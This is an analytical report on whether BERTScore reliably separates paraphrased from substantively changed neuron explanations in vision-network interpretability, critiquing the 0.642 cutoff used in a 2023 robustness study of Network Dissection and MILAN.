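# Can BERTScore tell a changed neuron explanation from a paraphrase?

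## Neuron explanations and what it means for one to change

A neuron explanation is a word or short phrase, such as "bus" or "vertical lines", that describes what makes one neuron of a neural network respond. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, generate these explanations automatically because a modern network has too many neurons to inspect by hand. The explanations must be stable to be of much use, because a reader has little reason to trust either word if an invisible change to some images turns "bus" into "bed".

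Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, tested whether neuron explanations are stable and concluded that they aren't. Some of the explanations were free-text phrases. To compare the old and new phrases, they used F1-BERT, a form of the text-similarity score BERTScore, and counted an explanation as changed when the score was low enough. Their conclusion about phrases is therefore only as reliable as the score's ability to tell a new explanation from a paraphrase of the old one.

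### How a neuron gets its label

The networks here are convolutional image classifiers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly it responded at every position. Srivastava and colleagues use "neuron" for a whole channel, as the methods they tested do, because the same filter weights produce every value in it. A neuron responds to buses if its values are high where the buses are.

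To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher runs the network, without training it further, on a collection of images called the probing dataset and records the neuron's activation map for each image. Several explanation methods then set a threshold that only the neuron's highest activations pass, enlarge each map to the size of its image, and mark the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask for each image, showing the parts that activated the neuron most strongly. The methods differ in how they turn these masks into words.

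Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, choose the word from a fixed list. They pooled several image collections in which most pixels already carried labels, 1,197 different ones in all, for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron and each label, their method (also called Network Dissection) computes the overlap between the neuron's masks and the regions that carry the label, summed over the dataset:

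IoU = |mask ∩ labelled region| / |mask ∪ labelled region|

IoU stands for intersection over union. A perfect match would give 1, but real values are far lower. Bau and colleagues accept a neuron as a detector for a label if the IoU is above 0.04. Srivastava and colleagues use as their running example a neuron labeled "bus" with an IoU of 0.15. If several labels pass, the method keeps the one with the highest IoU.

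A fixed list can't contain everything. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, wanted explanations like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", and built a method called MILAN that writes them. MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, together with their masks. Two models, both trained on about 60,000 descriptions that crowd workers wrote for some 20,000 neurons, then judge candidate phrases. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person shown the masked images E would describe them with the phrase d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any neuron at all. From a pool of up to 50 candidates MILAN picks the phrase with the highest value of

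log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The subtracted term penalizes phrases that people write about everything. The highest-scoring descriptions tend to be short, averaging 2.7 words in tests by Hernandez and colleagues, compared with 4.5 for the human descriptions. They warn that these descriptions are "partial" and potentially "noisy" accounts of what a neuron does.

### Checking for a change

The robustness question is whether a neuron keeps its explanation when the method is run again on slightly altered probing images, with the network unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an auditor who wants to know whether a vision model has neurons for particular skin colours. The auditor may have to rely on probing images that the model's developer supplies, and a developer with something to hide could alter them imperceptibly.

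With Network Dissection, a program can check whether an explanation has changed by comparing two labels. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms when they built their list, so different labels should mean different concepts. But a new label need not contradict the old one. A pixel in their dataset can be "cat", "leg" and "black" at once, and the method reports only the label with the highest overlap. If a neuron has an overlap of 0.11 for "cat" and 0.10 for "leg", a tiny disturbance could reverse the order and change the label, even though both words were about equally apt.

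Comparing strings isn't enough to tell whether a MILAN explanation has changed. "Car windows" and "vehicle windows" are different strings, but few people would call that a change of explanation. Someone has to read the two phrases and judge, or a program has to compute how similar they are.

The second kind of program works on tokens, the units into which a language model splits text. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into fragments. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that we can treat as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. In models like those behind BERTScore, the embedding is contextual, meaning it depends on the words around the token. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, u · v / (|u| |v|). Arrows that point the same way have cosine 1, whatever their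 lengths, and arrows at right angles have cosine 0. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the token in the other that gives the highest cosine.

The cosine compares only words, without using the neuron or the images. In some senses of "the same explanation", words alone can't determine whether two explanations are the same.

### Three senses of "the same explanation"

Two phrases can be the same in meaning. A reader who has never seen the network could settle this with a dictionary.

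Two differently worded explanations can also pick out the same image regions. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a function that takes an image and returns the probability that the concept is present. Under this definition, two phrases are the same concept if they give the same value on every image, even if their wording differs. Comparing the phrases pixel by pixel, with masks in place of whole images, may give a different answer.

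Two descriptions can also be equally true of the neuron. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests this by feeding a description to an image generator, showing the generated pictures to the network, and measuring how often the neuron responds more strongly to one of them than to an ordinary control image. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every generated picture gets a stronger response than every control. By this test, two descriptions with the same score fit the neuron equally well, however different they sound.

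Roughly speaking, sameness of meaning is the strictest of these standards and equal truth the loosest. Synonyms pick out the same regions, and phrases that pick out the same regions overlap equally with any neuron's masks, but the converse is false in both cases. Hernandez and colleagues show a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, for which MILAN's description leaves out the cupcakes. A description that left out the dogs instead might have been just as true, even though it would share no meaning with the original and pick out none of the same pixels.

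(There is a wrinkle with MILAN. Its criterion depends on how people talk as well as on the regions, so two synonyms can get different values, with the more natural wording ahead. A small disturbance could in principle swap one synonym for the other while the regions hardly move.)

Three pairs from the 2023 study, each a description before and after a disturbance, show how far the senses can come apart.

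"Vehicle windows" became "car windows", which has a narrower meaning because buses and trains have windows too. But if all 15 of the neuron's top images show cars, the two phrases describe the same regions, and they would differ only on images of other vehicles. Most readers would accept this as a rewording. Srivastava and colleagues were similarly lenient in one experiment that aimed to turn a description into "beds", where they counted "furniture" as a success.

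"Doors" became "wall", and I can't see a reading of "same explanation" that this pair satisfies comfortably. The words have different meanings. They would be close on the whole-image definition, because an image that contains a door usually contains a wall, but the masks cut out regions, and a door and the wall around it occupy different pixels. Unless the neuron responds to the boundary between the two, at most one of the phrases describes it well.

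It is hard to find a reading of "the same explanation" that this pair satisfies.

One neuron's explanation changed from "vertical lines" to "fencing". The phrases differ in meaning, but if the neuron's top images show picket fences, both describe the pickets. Bau and colleagues report a similar case, in which their method labelled a neuron "crosswalk" and a person who had looked at the same neuron wrote "horizontal lines". Which phrase is more accurate depends on how the neuron responds to stripes that are not part of a fence or a crossing, and the top images may not contain any. Kopf and colleagues note more generally that the most activating images show only the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour.

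In this report, a paraphrase is a new wording of the same claim about the neuron, and a substantive change is a new explanation with a different claim. "Car windows" is close enough to a paraphrase, and "wall" is a substantive change. A switch from "dog faces" to "cupcakes" is also substantive, even if both descriptions are equally good, because a reader would expect different behavior from the neuron. Whether "fencing" is a paraphrase of "vertical lines" depends on what a description is for. The two are equivalent as summaries of 15 pictures of fences, but not as predictions about new pictures.

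### From a low score to a fragile method

Srivastava and colleagues end with the claim that neuron explanation methods are not robust. For free-text explanations, the argument has this form:

1. The descriptions before and after the disturbance get a low similarity score.
2. So the meaning has changed.
3. So the explanation of the neuron has changed.
4. So the method is not robust.

Using a score to judge whether meaning has changed assumes that rewordings score high and only real differences score low. Srivastava and colleagues partly checked this by reading pairs and judging whether the meaning was the same when they set their cutoff. But the choice of measure can greatly distort the result. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of explanation, ranked lists of the words that swayed a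 text classifier. In their opening example, "puked" replaces "vomit" in a patient's complaint, and the similarity between the two resulting lists ranges from 0.10 to 0.90 out of 1, depending on which of nine measures is used. Standard measures for such lists treat the two verbs as unrelated items. An embedding score should handle synonyms better, but how much better it does on phrases of two or three words needs to be tested.

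Treating every change in a description's meaning as a changed explanation applies the strictest standard of sameness. If "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines" can both describe the same undisturbed neuron, a difference in meaning doesn't guarantee that the method has changed its account of what the neuron responds to. A change in meaning can still be a problem for users who act on the wording, such as an auditor who searches descriptions for the word "face", but it is less convincing as evidence that the method no longer identifies what the neuron responds to.

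The last step assumes, among other things, that the explanation would have stayed the same without the disturbance, or at least under some equally ordinary choice of images. Yan and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 random resamples of a probing dataset, with no noise added, and running the explanation method on each. Some neurons got several different labels. Labels varied less with Network Dissection than with CLIP-Dissect, the other method they tried, which matches images to words with a separate image-and-text model. They counted only identical labels as agreement, so switching between near-synonyms would also look like instability. A larger change of images has a larger effect. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, from 2022, compared explanations from two parts of Network Dissection's own image collection and found them very different.

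*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) concludes that such explanations only hold for images of the same kind as the probing images. Given this, the number of explanations that change under noise means little unless we also know how many change without it.

When a disturbance changes a neuron's explanation, the fault may lie partly with the network rather than the explanation method. The method works from the neuron's activations, so a disturbance that alters the activations has altered the thing to be explained. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) raises this objection for feature attribution, which marks the pixels that mattered for a single decision. It argues that tests built on adversarial attacks, which are disturbances designed to mislead a model, partly measure how well the model withstands attack. An experiment by Srivastava and colleagues suggests that the same is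 true for neurons. At the weakest designed disturbance they tried, Network Dissection's labels changed for 75.3% of the neurons they attacked in one layer of an ordinary classifier. When they swapped in a classifier of the same design that had been trained on disturbed images, the figure fell to 41.2%. The explanation method was the same in both runs, so a good part of the fragility belonged to the network. Each result therefore describes the method on a particular network with particular images, not the method in general. Still, 41.2% is a lot, and the auditor with doctored images gets a misleading label whichever part is at fault.

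Using a score to judge whether an explanation's meaning has changed can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when a paraphrase scores below the cutoff and is counted as a change, which makes a method look more fragile than it is. A missed change occurs when a substantive change scores above the cutoff, which makes the method look sturdier than it is. In the 2023 study, "doors" and "wall" scored above the cutoff, a missed change. "Vertical lines" and "fencing" scored well below it, and whether that was a false alarm depends on how the neuron responds to vertical lines that aren't fencing, such as the stripes on a shirt.

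## How F1-BERT scores a pair of short labels

F1-BERT scored the pair "doors" and "wall" higher than the pair "vertical lines" and "fencing". A reader can calculate the score by hand from the cosines between the words, and a few worked examples show how little of the original design still applies when each text is only a word or two long.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed *BERTScore* to grade machine translations and image captions against human-written texts. BLEU, the usual measure for translations, counts the words and word sequences that two texts share, so it gives no credit for synonyms. Against the human sentence "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". A score based on embeddings can give "imported" some credit because its embedding is close to that of "foreign".

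### The formulas

BERTScore embeds the two texts separately. For English the default model is RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of the language model BERT, and the embeddings come from layer 17. (Zhang and colleagues chose the layer by its agreement with human ratings of translations, so even this setting comes from full sentences.)

Call the human text x and the machine's text y, and write |x| and |y| for their numbers of tokens. Then

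recall R = (1/|x|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision P = (1/|y|) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

To compute recall, BERTScore finds the highest cosine similarity between each token in the human text and any token in the machine's text, then averages these values. Precision is the same calculation for each token in the machine's text, matched against the human text. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is near their ordinary average when they are similar and closer to the lower one when they differ. The matching is greedy, meaning that BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, even if another token has the same match.

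Neither the older nor the newer explanation of a neuron is a human-written reference. F1 is the same whichever one is treated as the reference, because swapping the texts only swaps P and R.

A match between "the" and "the" is weak evidence that two texts agree, so BERTScore can also weight each token by its inverse document frequency, or idf:

idf(w) = −log(m / M)

Here M is the number of human-written reference texts in the whole test, and m is the number of those that contain the token w, so rare tokens get high weights. Weighted recall multiplies each token's best cosine by its idf, then divides the total by the sum of the idfs instead of by |x|. The weighting is off by default because its benefit was inconsistent, according to the package's release notes as reproduced by Safety CLI, a service that monitors Python software.

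### How well it works on sentences

Zhang and colleagues mostly tested whether BERTScore ranks whole systems as people do. Their main data came from the 2018 round of WMT, an annual evaluation of machine translation, with 149 systems and 14 language pairs. They averaged each system's scores over all its sentences and correlated the averages with human ratings. For translation into English, F1 reached a correlation of at least 0.988 for six of the seven source languages. (The exception was Turkish, at 0.499, with only five systems to rank.)

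BERTScore agrees with human raters much less closely on single sentences. Zhang and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, roughly the share of comparisons where the score and the raters agree on the better translation, minus the share where they disagree. For translations into English, τ ranged from 0.264 to 0.550. At 0.264, the score agrees with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging over thousands of sentences hides most of these errors, but a robustness study has to decide neuron by neuron whether an explanation changed. If the errors lean one way, they bias the study's count of changed explanations.

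Captions resemble neuron explanations more than translations do, and F1 did badly on them. Across twelve captioning systems, F1 had a correlation of 0.322 with the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. The correlation was 0.888 for recall alone, −0.105 for precision alone, and 0.606 for METEOR, an older word-matching measure that also accepts listed synonyms. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 overall because it was more consistent than recall or precision on translations. Twelve systems are too few to rule out F1 for labels, but the captioning result doesn't support using it.

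Paraphrase detection is the closest task to telling a paraphrase from a substantive change. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs of Quora questions, some duplicates and others related but different. They report the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random non-paraphrase pair. For F1, the area was 0.761 on the Quora pairs and 0.685 on PAWS, a harder set made by swapping words, so that "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York".

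That result is good compared with those of other metrics, since BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527, almost chance. Still, on the ordinary questions, a related but different question outscored a real duplicate about one time in four. When neuron explanations change, the new one is often related to the old one, and both contain far fewer words to compare than the questions do.

### One word each

Take two labels of one token each, such as "doors" and "wall", if each is a single token. Every average now runs over one token and every maximum has one option, so

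R = P = F1 = cos(doors, wall)

The matching and the averaging have dropped out, and a single cosine decides everything.

Short labels also contain little context for each word. The label "crane" has no surrounding words, so its embedding can't reflect whether the neuron responds to the machine or the bird.

Language models like RoBERTa add a marker at the start and end of each text, and these markers get embeddings too. mbrs, a separate library that calls BERTScore's own matching function, gives the markers zero weight in the averages but still lets ordinary tokens match them. de Langen (2024), in *Source code for speechbrain.utils.bertscore*, confirms that the original implementation allows these matches, and disables them by default in his own version for a speech toolkit.

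"Doors" has three possible partners: "wall" and the two markers around it. If a marker is closest, recall does not depend on "wall". One such match barely changes the average for a twenty-word sentence, but it determines the entire recall score for a one-word label. The equation above holds only if each word is closer to the other word than to either marker, or if the software excludes the markers. Only a test on real labels could show how often this matters.

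RoBERTa's tokenizer treats a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it, and the first word of a text has no space before it unless the software adds one. According to the release notes, a change in a library that BERTScore uses once removed that space, which lowered the agreement with human ratings until the developers restored it. The missing space affects only the first word of a text, which is a small part of a sentence but the whole of a one-word label.

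The tokenizer splits some words into pieces, and each piece counts as a full token. If "crosswalk" splits in two, comparing it with "road" matches two tokens against one, although each label is a single word. In a longer phrase, a word split in two gets twice the weight of an unsplit word, regardless of its meaning.

### Two words each

Consider the change from "vehicle windows" to "car windows". Suppose that the cosine is 0.90 for vehicle/car and 0.98 for windows/windows. (These values are illustrative, like all the word cosines in this section. The second falls short of 1 because the embedding of "windows" depends slightly on the word before it.) If each word's best partner is its counterpart, then

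R = P = F1 = (0.90 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.94

The shared word supplies 0.49 of the 0.94, a little over half.

The repeated word is harmless when the other word is a near-synonym. But if "car windows" became "car doors", with cosines of 0.98 for car/car and 0.88 for windows/doors, the score would be 0.93. With just "windows" and "doors" as the labels, it would be 0.88. The neuron's explanation switches from one part of a car to another in both cases, but the repeated "car" raises the score by 0.05, to only 0.01 below the score for the near-paraphrase. Longer phrases dilute a change further. If one word in five is replaced, the other four supply about four fifths of the score.

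Would idf weighting help, by taking weight away from the shared word? It depends on which word is rare. Suppose "windows" and "doors" each occur in a tenth of the descriptions, and "vehicle" and "car" each in a hundredth. The idf of the rarer words is then twice as high, because log 100 = 2 log 10. For "vehicle windows" and "car windows" the weighted score is

(2 × 0.90 + 0.98) / 3 ≈ 0.927

and for "car windows" and "car doors" it is

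(2 × 0.98 + 0.88) / 3 ≈ 0.947

The weighting has scored the substantive change above the near-paraphrase because the word that stayed the same was the rare one. With other word frequencies, it would have scored the near-paraphrase further above the substantive change. Rarity is a reasonable guide to which words carry the content of a sentence, where the common words are mostly "the" and "of", but short labels have few such words to discount.

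idf also needs a decent number of references. The README of BERTScore's *bert score* package warns that the weights become inaccurate when the set is small, and the extreme case is easy to work out. With only one reference, every token in it occurs in 100% of the references, so every idf is −log 1 = 0 and weighted recall is 0/0. de Langen's version stops with an error if someone tries this.

Greedy matching matters again when the labels differ in length. If "vertical lines" becomes "fencing", and "fencing" is one token, both old words have to match it. Suppose the cosines are 0.84 for vertical/fencing and 0.88 for lines/fencing. Recall is their average, 0.86, and precision is the higher of the two, 0.88, so F1 is about 0.87. The lower score for "vertical" reduces recall even if every fence in the neuron's top images has vertical pickets.

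### Rescaling

Raw scores bunch near the top of the range. With RoBERTa-large, they often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to a post by BERTScore's developers. Users had complained that good and bad examples got almost the same score, and version 0.3.0 of the package added an optional fix.

The fix needs a baseline b, the average score of sentence pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Rescaling is the straight line that sends b to 0 and leaves 1 at 1. A line through those two points has slope 1/(1 − b), which gives

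rescaled F = (F − b) / (1 − b)

With an illustrative b of 0.80, the raw score of 0.94 for "vehicle windows" and "car windows" becomes (0.94 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.70, and the raw score of 0.93 for "car windows" and "car doors" becomes 0.65. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies every difference by five, so the raw gap of 0.01 becomes 0.05.

Rescaling makes the scores easier to read, which is the only benefit Zhang and colleagues claim for it. Because it is linear with a positive slope, it keeps the scores in the same order. Any substantive change that outscores a paraphrase before rescaling therefore still outscores it afterwards, and the margin looks wider. Cutoffs have to change with the scores, so a cutoff of c on the rescaled scores is equivalent to a cutoff of b + c(1 − b) on the raw scores.

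The developers computed the baseline b by averaging the scores of randomly paired sentences from Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages. They used a million pairs according to the paper, but a million sentences, and hence half a million pairs, according to the post. Precision, recall and F1 each have a separate baseline for every combination of language, model and layer.

The examples in the package's documentation are enough to recover the value for the default English model. The README of BERTScore scores the same two files both ways and gets an F1 of 0.959333 raw and 0.759045 rescaled. Solving

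(0.959333 − b) / (1 − b) = 0.759045

gives b ≈ 0.831. The developers' post has a second example, in which the average score on a set of German-to-English translations drops from 0.9311 to 0.5758. That implies 0.838, so the figure is good to about 0.01. With b at 0.831, rescaling stretches differences almost sixfold.

The baseline b comes from sentences, however, so a rescaled score of 0 means "as similar as two random sentences from the web". There is no reason to expect two random labels to score the same. BERTScore matches each token in a sentence with the most similar of perhaps twenty tokens in the other, and two random English sentences usually share a few words like "the" and "of", which match each other well. A two-word label offers only about two tokens to match and seldom has any function words. Both differences should push the raw scores of unrelated labels below b, making their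 rescaled scores negative. But isolated words might get similar embeddings simply because each stands alone at the start of a text, which would raise the scores. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger. A researcher could instead compute b from random pairs of labels, since the package has accepted custom baseline files since version 0.3.6.

### Raw and rescaled scores in print

Both kinds of score appear in research on neuron explanations, often under the bare name "BERTScore". *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which introduced MILAN, mostly reports scores of about 0.3 to 0.5 when comparing MILAN's descriptions with people's. *DeViL* (2023), which trained another description model on the same human data, reports an average of 0.362 for MILAN. But in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), MILAN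 scores 0.8206 and the paper's own method, Describe-and-Dissect, scores 0.8286. Although that test compared descriptions with the class names of a classifier's output neurons, this difference alone is unlikely to explain scores this much higher.

Neither the MILAN paper nor the one by Bai and colleagues states alongside its scores whether they are rescaled, so this has to be inferred. The MILAN scores look rescaled, because a rival method in the same table averages between 0.01 and 0.03. Raw averages that low would be very odd when random sentences get 0.83 with the default model. The scores from Bai and colleagues look raw. If their 0.82 were rescaled, the raw score would be about 0.97, which would make MILAN's descriptions nearly identical to the class names. But a sentence-embedding model that Bai and colleagues also tried gave the same descriptions an average cosine of only 0.28.

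If both papers used the default English model, with b at 0.831, the figures convert as follows.

| Comparison | Score in print | Raw equivalent | Rescaled equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN and human descriptions (ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet) | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| MILAN and class names (ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet) | 0.8206 | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| Describe-and-Dissect and class names (same network) | 0.8286 | 0.83 | −0.02 |

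On a common scale, MILAN scores higher against human descriptions than against class names, although its printed score for class names is more than twice as high. For both methods, the class-name scores are also slightly below the average for random web sentences. The descriptions may be poor, but in a separate test by Bai and colleagues, on neurons from other layers, people gave Describe-and-Dissect an average of more than 4 out of 5. A baseline that is too high for short labels would also produce these low scores.

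Authors can prevent this confusion by reporting the one-line code that the package prints. The code lists the model, the layer, the idf setting and the software version, and includes "rescaled" if the scores were rescaled. In the README, the package's developers ask authors to include this code in their papers.

The 2023 robustness study by Srivastava and colleagues uses a cutoff of 0.642, far below the 0.83 that the default model gives to random sentences. If that were a raw score, almost nothing would count as changed, so their scores are probably rescaled, unless they used a model with a much lower baseline. With the default model, a rescaled 0.642 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.94.

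## The 2023 robustness study and its cutoff of 0.642

Srivastava and colleagues explained each neuron twice, once with ordinary probing images and once with some or all of those images altered by random noise or by perturbations designed to change the explanation. They counted a neuron as "manipulated" if the two explanations differed enough, and most of their main results are percentages of manipulated neurons.

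The neurons came from two standard image classifiers. VGG16 was trained to recognize scenes in Places365, and ResNet50 was trained on the object photographs of ImageNet. Network Dissection probed the neurons with its own collection of 63,296 labelled images. For VGG16, MILAN used the 36,500 Places365 validation images, so the two methods used different images as well as producing different kinds of explanation.

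### Two criteria for a change

For Network Dissection, the study counts every change of label and uses no similarity score. One neuron went from "bus" to "bed" and another from "pot" to "stove". Both changes count equally, although a stove is more closely related to a pot than a bed is to a bus.

For MILAN, a description counts as changed if it has an F1-BERT score of 0.642 or lower against the original.

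Srivastava and colleagues adopted the cutoff to compare the two methods, but the criteria aren't equally strict. Network Dissection's rule would count a switch from "vehicle windows" to "car windows" as a change. Applying that rule to MILAN could raise its percentages but not lower them, because identical descriptions score 1 and never fall below the cutoff. The study doesn't include this stricter count, which would have been useful beside the published one. The stricter count needs no cutoff, and it puts an upper limit on the number of real changes, since a description that stays the same word for word hasn't changed.

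### Where the cutoff came from

To set the cutoff of 0.642, Srivastava and colleagues took 500 random pairs of descriptions from before and after a disturbance and judged by hand whether each pair had the same meaning. They chose the score at which false alarms were as common as missed changes, so the cutoff gives the same total number of changes in those 500 pairs as the hand judgements.

However, equal numbers of the two errors can still mean few errors or many. With 10 false alarms and 10 missed changes, the score would misclassify 4% of the 500 pairs, and with 100 of each, 40%. The paper gives neither count, and everything in it is consistent with both possibilities.

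Some of the 500 pairs were probably identical, since many descriptions don't change under a weak disturbance. Identical pairs don't test a score, so the cutoff depends on the pairs that differed, and their number is unknown. The paper also doesn't state which layers and disturbances the pairs came from.

It is also unclear how many people judged the pairs or how often they agreed. This matters because MILAN's phrases are loose. Two careful readers could disagree about whether "plants" means the same as "green grass", and if they often did, the cutoff would partly reflect one person's idea of a synonym. Srivastava and colleagues also report no check on held-out pairs (judged pairs not used to choose the cutoff). The errors balance on the original 500 pairs because the cutoff was chosen to balance them, so only new pairs could show whether the balance holds elsewhere.

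The study also doesn't report the embedding model or the rescaling setting, and without them nobody can safely reuse 0.642. The lowest published score, 0.27 for a change from "birds" to "human faces", also suggests that the scores are rescaled. The citation for F1-BERT leads to a 2019 paper on the fragility of feature attribution instead of the BERTScore paper, so it doesn't fill in the missing details.

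In another experiment, the cutoff has the opposite role. Srivastava and colleagues used perturbations to try to turn each MILAN description into a chosen target, and counted a success when the new description scored above 0.642 against the target. They succeeded with at most 40% of VGG16's neurons. Here, a high score for two different concepts would make MILAN look easier to steer than it is. For example, if the target were "wall" and the new description were "doors", the attempt would count as a success. The 500 pairs are not evidence for this use of the cutoff, because they matched descriptions with their own originals rather than with targets.

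### The published pairs

The table lists all fifteen pairs of phrases that Srivastava and colleagues published with scores, from the highest score to the lowest. The last column shows how each pair reads from its wording alone, and "open" means that the phrases differ in meaning but could describe the same images.

| Before | After | F1-BERT | Counted as | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle windows | car windows | 0.942 | unchanged | near-paraphrase |
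| doors | wall | 0.858 | unchanged | substantive change |
| the top of round objects | circular shaped objects | 0.659 | unchanged | near-paraphrase |
| containers | circular object | 0.638 | changed | open |
| doors | buildings | 0.604 | changed | substantive change |
| items with straight features | rounded edges in pictures | 0.58 | changed | substantive change |
| signs and grids | red colored object with text | 0.564 | changed | open |
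| blue areas in pictures | blue skies | 0.552 | changed | open |
| plants | green grass | 0.49 | changed | open |
| a table | body parts | 0.45 | changed | substantive change |
| edges of objects | the color red | 0.45 | changed | substantive change |
| trees and flowers | green colored objects | 0.422 | changed | open |
| top of a building | red and white colored objects | 0.38 | changed | substantive change |
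| vertical lines | fencing | 0.327 | changed | open |
| birds | human faces | 0.27 | changed | substantive change |

The cutoff works fairly well on the easy cases. Unrelated pairs, such as "birds" and "human faces" or "a table" and "body parts", score far below 0.642, while "vehicle windows" and "car windows" score far above it.

The one definite error is a missed change from "doors" to "wall", which scores well above the cutoff, by 0.216. Another neuron's explanation changed from "doors" to "buildings", and that pair scores 0.254 lower, below the cutoff. The difference is strange because both changes replace a door with the structure around it, and a door belongs to a building at least as much as it belongs to a wall.

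A different cutoff would not fix this. To count "doors" and "wall" as a change, the cutoff would have to be at least 0.858. It would then also flag "the top of round objects" and "circular shaped objects", which score 0.659, although "round" and "circular" are synonyms and the only other meaningful loss is "the top of". No cutoff can class both pairs correctly, because the pair with the substantive change has the higher score.

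Lowering the cutoff causes the same problem. Counting "blue skies" as a fair rewording of "blue areas in pictures" would require a cutoff below 0.552. But "items with straight features" and "rounded edges in pictures" score 0.58, so that neuron would also count as unchanged, even though its new description is nearly the opposite of the old one.

Three of the changes narrow a description without contradicting it, since cars are vehicles, blue skies are blue areas, and grass is a plant. These pairs score 0.942, 0.552 and 0.49, a range of about 0.45 for what is arguably the same kind of change. The repeated noun in the first pair raises its score somewhat.

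*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by two of the study's authors and a colleague, examines scores that grade how well a label fits a neuron. It proposes two sanity checks for these scores and reports that many common ones don't change even after massive changes to the labels. F1-BERT compares one label with another instead, but it has a related problem, since it barely reacts when "doors" becomes "wall", and should probably be tested in a similar way.

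The six open pairs are harder to judge. Srivastava and colleagues asked whether two descriptions had the same meaning, and by that standard all six have changed and the score is correct. By the looser standard of picking out the same image regions, any of the six could be a false alarm. "Containers" and "circular object" might both describe bowls seen from above, and a red road sign with lettering is both a sign and a "red colored object with text". The published lists leave out the neurons' images, so a reader can't settle these cases from the paper.

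"Containers" and "circular object" also score only 0.004 below the cutoff, while the round objects score 0.017 above it. Another random draw of 500 pairs could easily have moved the cutoff by that much.

These fifteen pairs are samples, and Srivastava and colleagues picked six of them to illustrate scores below the cutoff. One missed change in fifteen therefore shows that such errors occur, but not how often. Under the rule used to set the cutoff, if the 500 judged pairs contained missed changes like "doors" and "wall", they contained equally many false alarms, though none of the printed pairs is clearly a false alarm by the study's own standard.

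All fifteen pairs come from designed perturbations. The study includes no examples from its random-noise experiments, where more of the changes might be rewordings. One of its two best-known figures comes from those experiments.

### Which headline figures depend on F1-BERT

Srivastava and colleagues report in their abstract that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changed the explanations of up to 28% of neurons in the deeper layers, and that designed perturbations changed more than 80% while disturbing less than 10% of the images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the random noise typically shifts a pixel by about 2% of the full range, which is too little to notice. They identify the method behind each figure only in the detailed results, where the 28% depends on F1-BERT and the 80% does not.

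This table gives the results for VGG16's last convolutional layer when every probing image carries Gaussian noise, the ordinary bell-curve kind.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection: labels changed | MILAN: descriptions at or below 0.642 | MILAN: average F1-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% | 0.886 |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% | 0.832 |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% | 0.787 |
| 0.04 | 13.5% | 38.3% | 0.767 |
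| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% | 0.742 |

The 28% in the abstract matches MILAN's 28.7%, or 147 of the layer's 512 neurons. The descriptions of these neurons all count as changed because of their F1-BERT scores. Network Dissection's figure for the same noise is 6.1%, or 31 neurons, and this is the only one of the two results left for a reader who distrusts F1-BERT.

The words "up to" also matter. MILAN's rate drops to 11.3% when only a fifth of the images carry the noise.

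The gap doesn't establish that MILAN is almost five times as fragile as Network Dissection, because the two columns use different criteria and different probing images. MILAN also builds each description from just 15 top images, so swapping a few of them may matter more than it does for a method that adds up overlaps across its whole collection. These differences could account for much of the gap, and so could false alarms. The published numbers aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

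The results at the weakest noise level give some reason to suspect that many of the changed MILAN descriptions are only rewordings. At 0.01, Network Dissection changes 4 of 512 labels, while 94 MILAN descriptions (18.4%) score below the cutoff. When the noise rises to 0.05, Network Dissection's count grows more than twentyfold, but MILAN's only a little more than doubles. One possible reason is that for many neurons, MILAN's candidate phrases have nearly equal scores, so almost any noise can change which one it picks. If those phrases mean roughly the same thing, a good part of the 18.4% is only rewording, but otherwise MILAN really is that unstable.

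A second kind of noise, Bernoulli noise, complicates the comparison further because it affects Network Dissection much more strongly but hardly changes MILAN's score. At 0.05, it raises Network Dissection's rate from about 18% to 41.6% but lowers MILAN's average score only from 0.742 to 0.730. The Network Dissection result also gives the study's general conclusion some support that doesn't depend on F1-BERT, because it shows that random noise alone can change two fifths of the labels in a layer. At 0.02, though, Network Dissection's highest rate under any noise in the study is 12.5%, well short of 28%.

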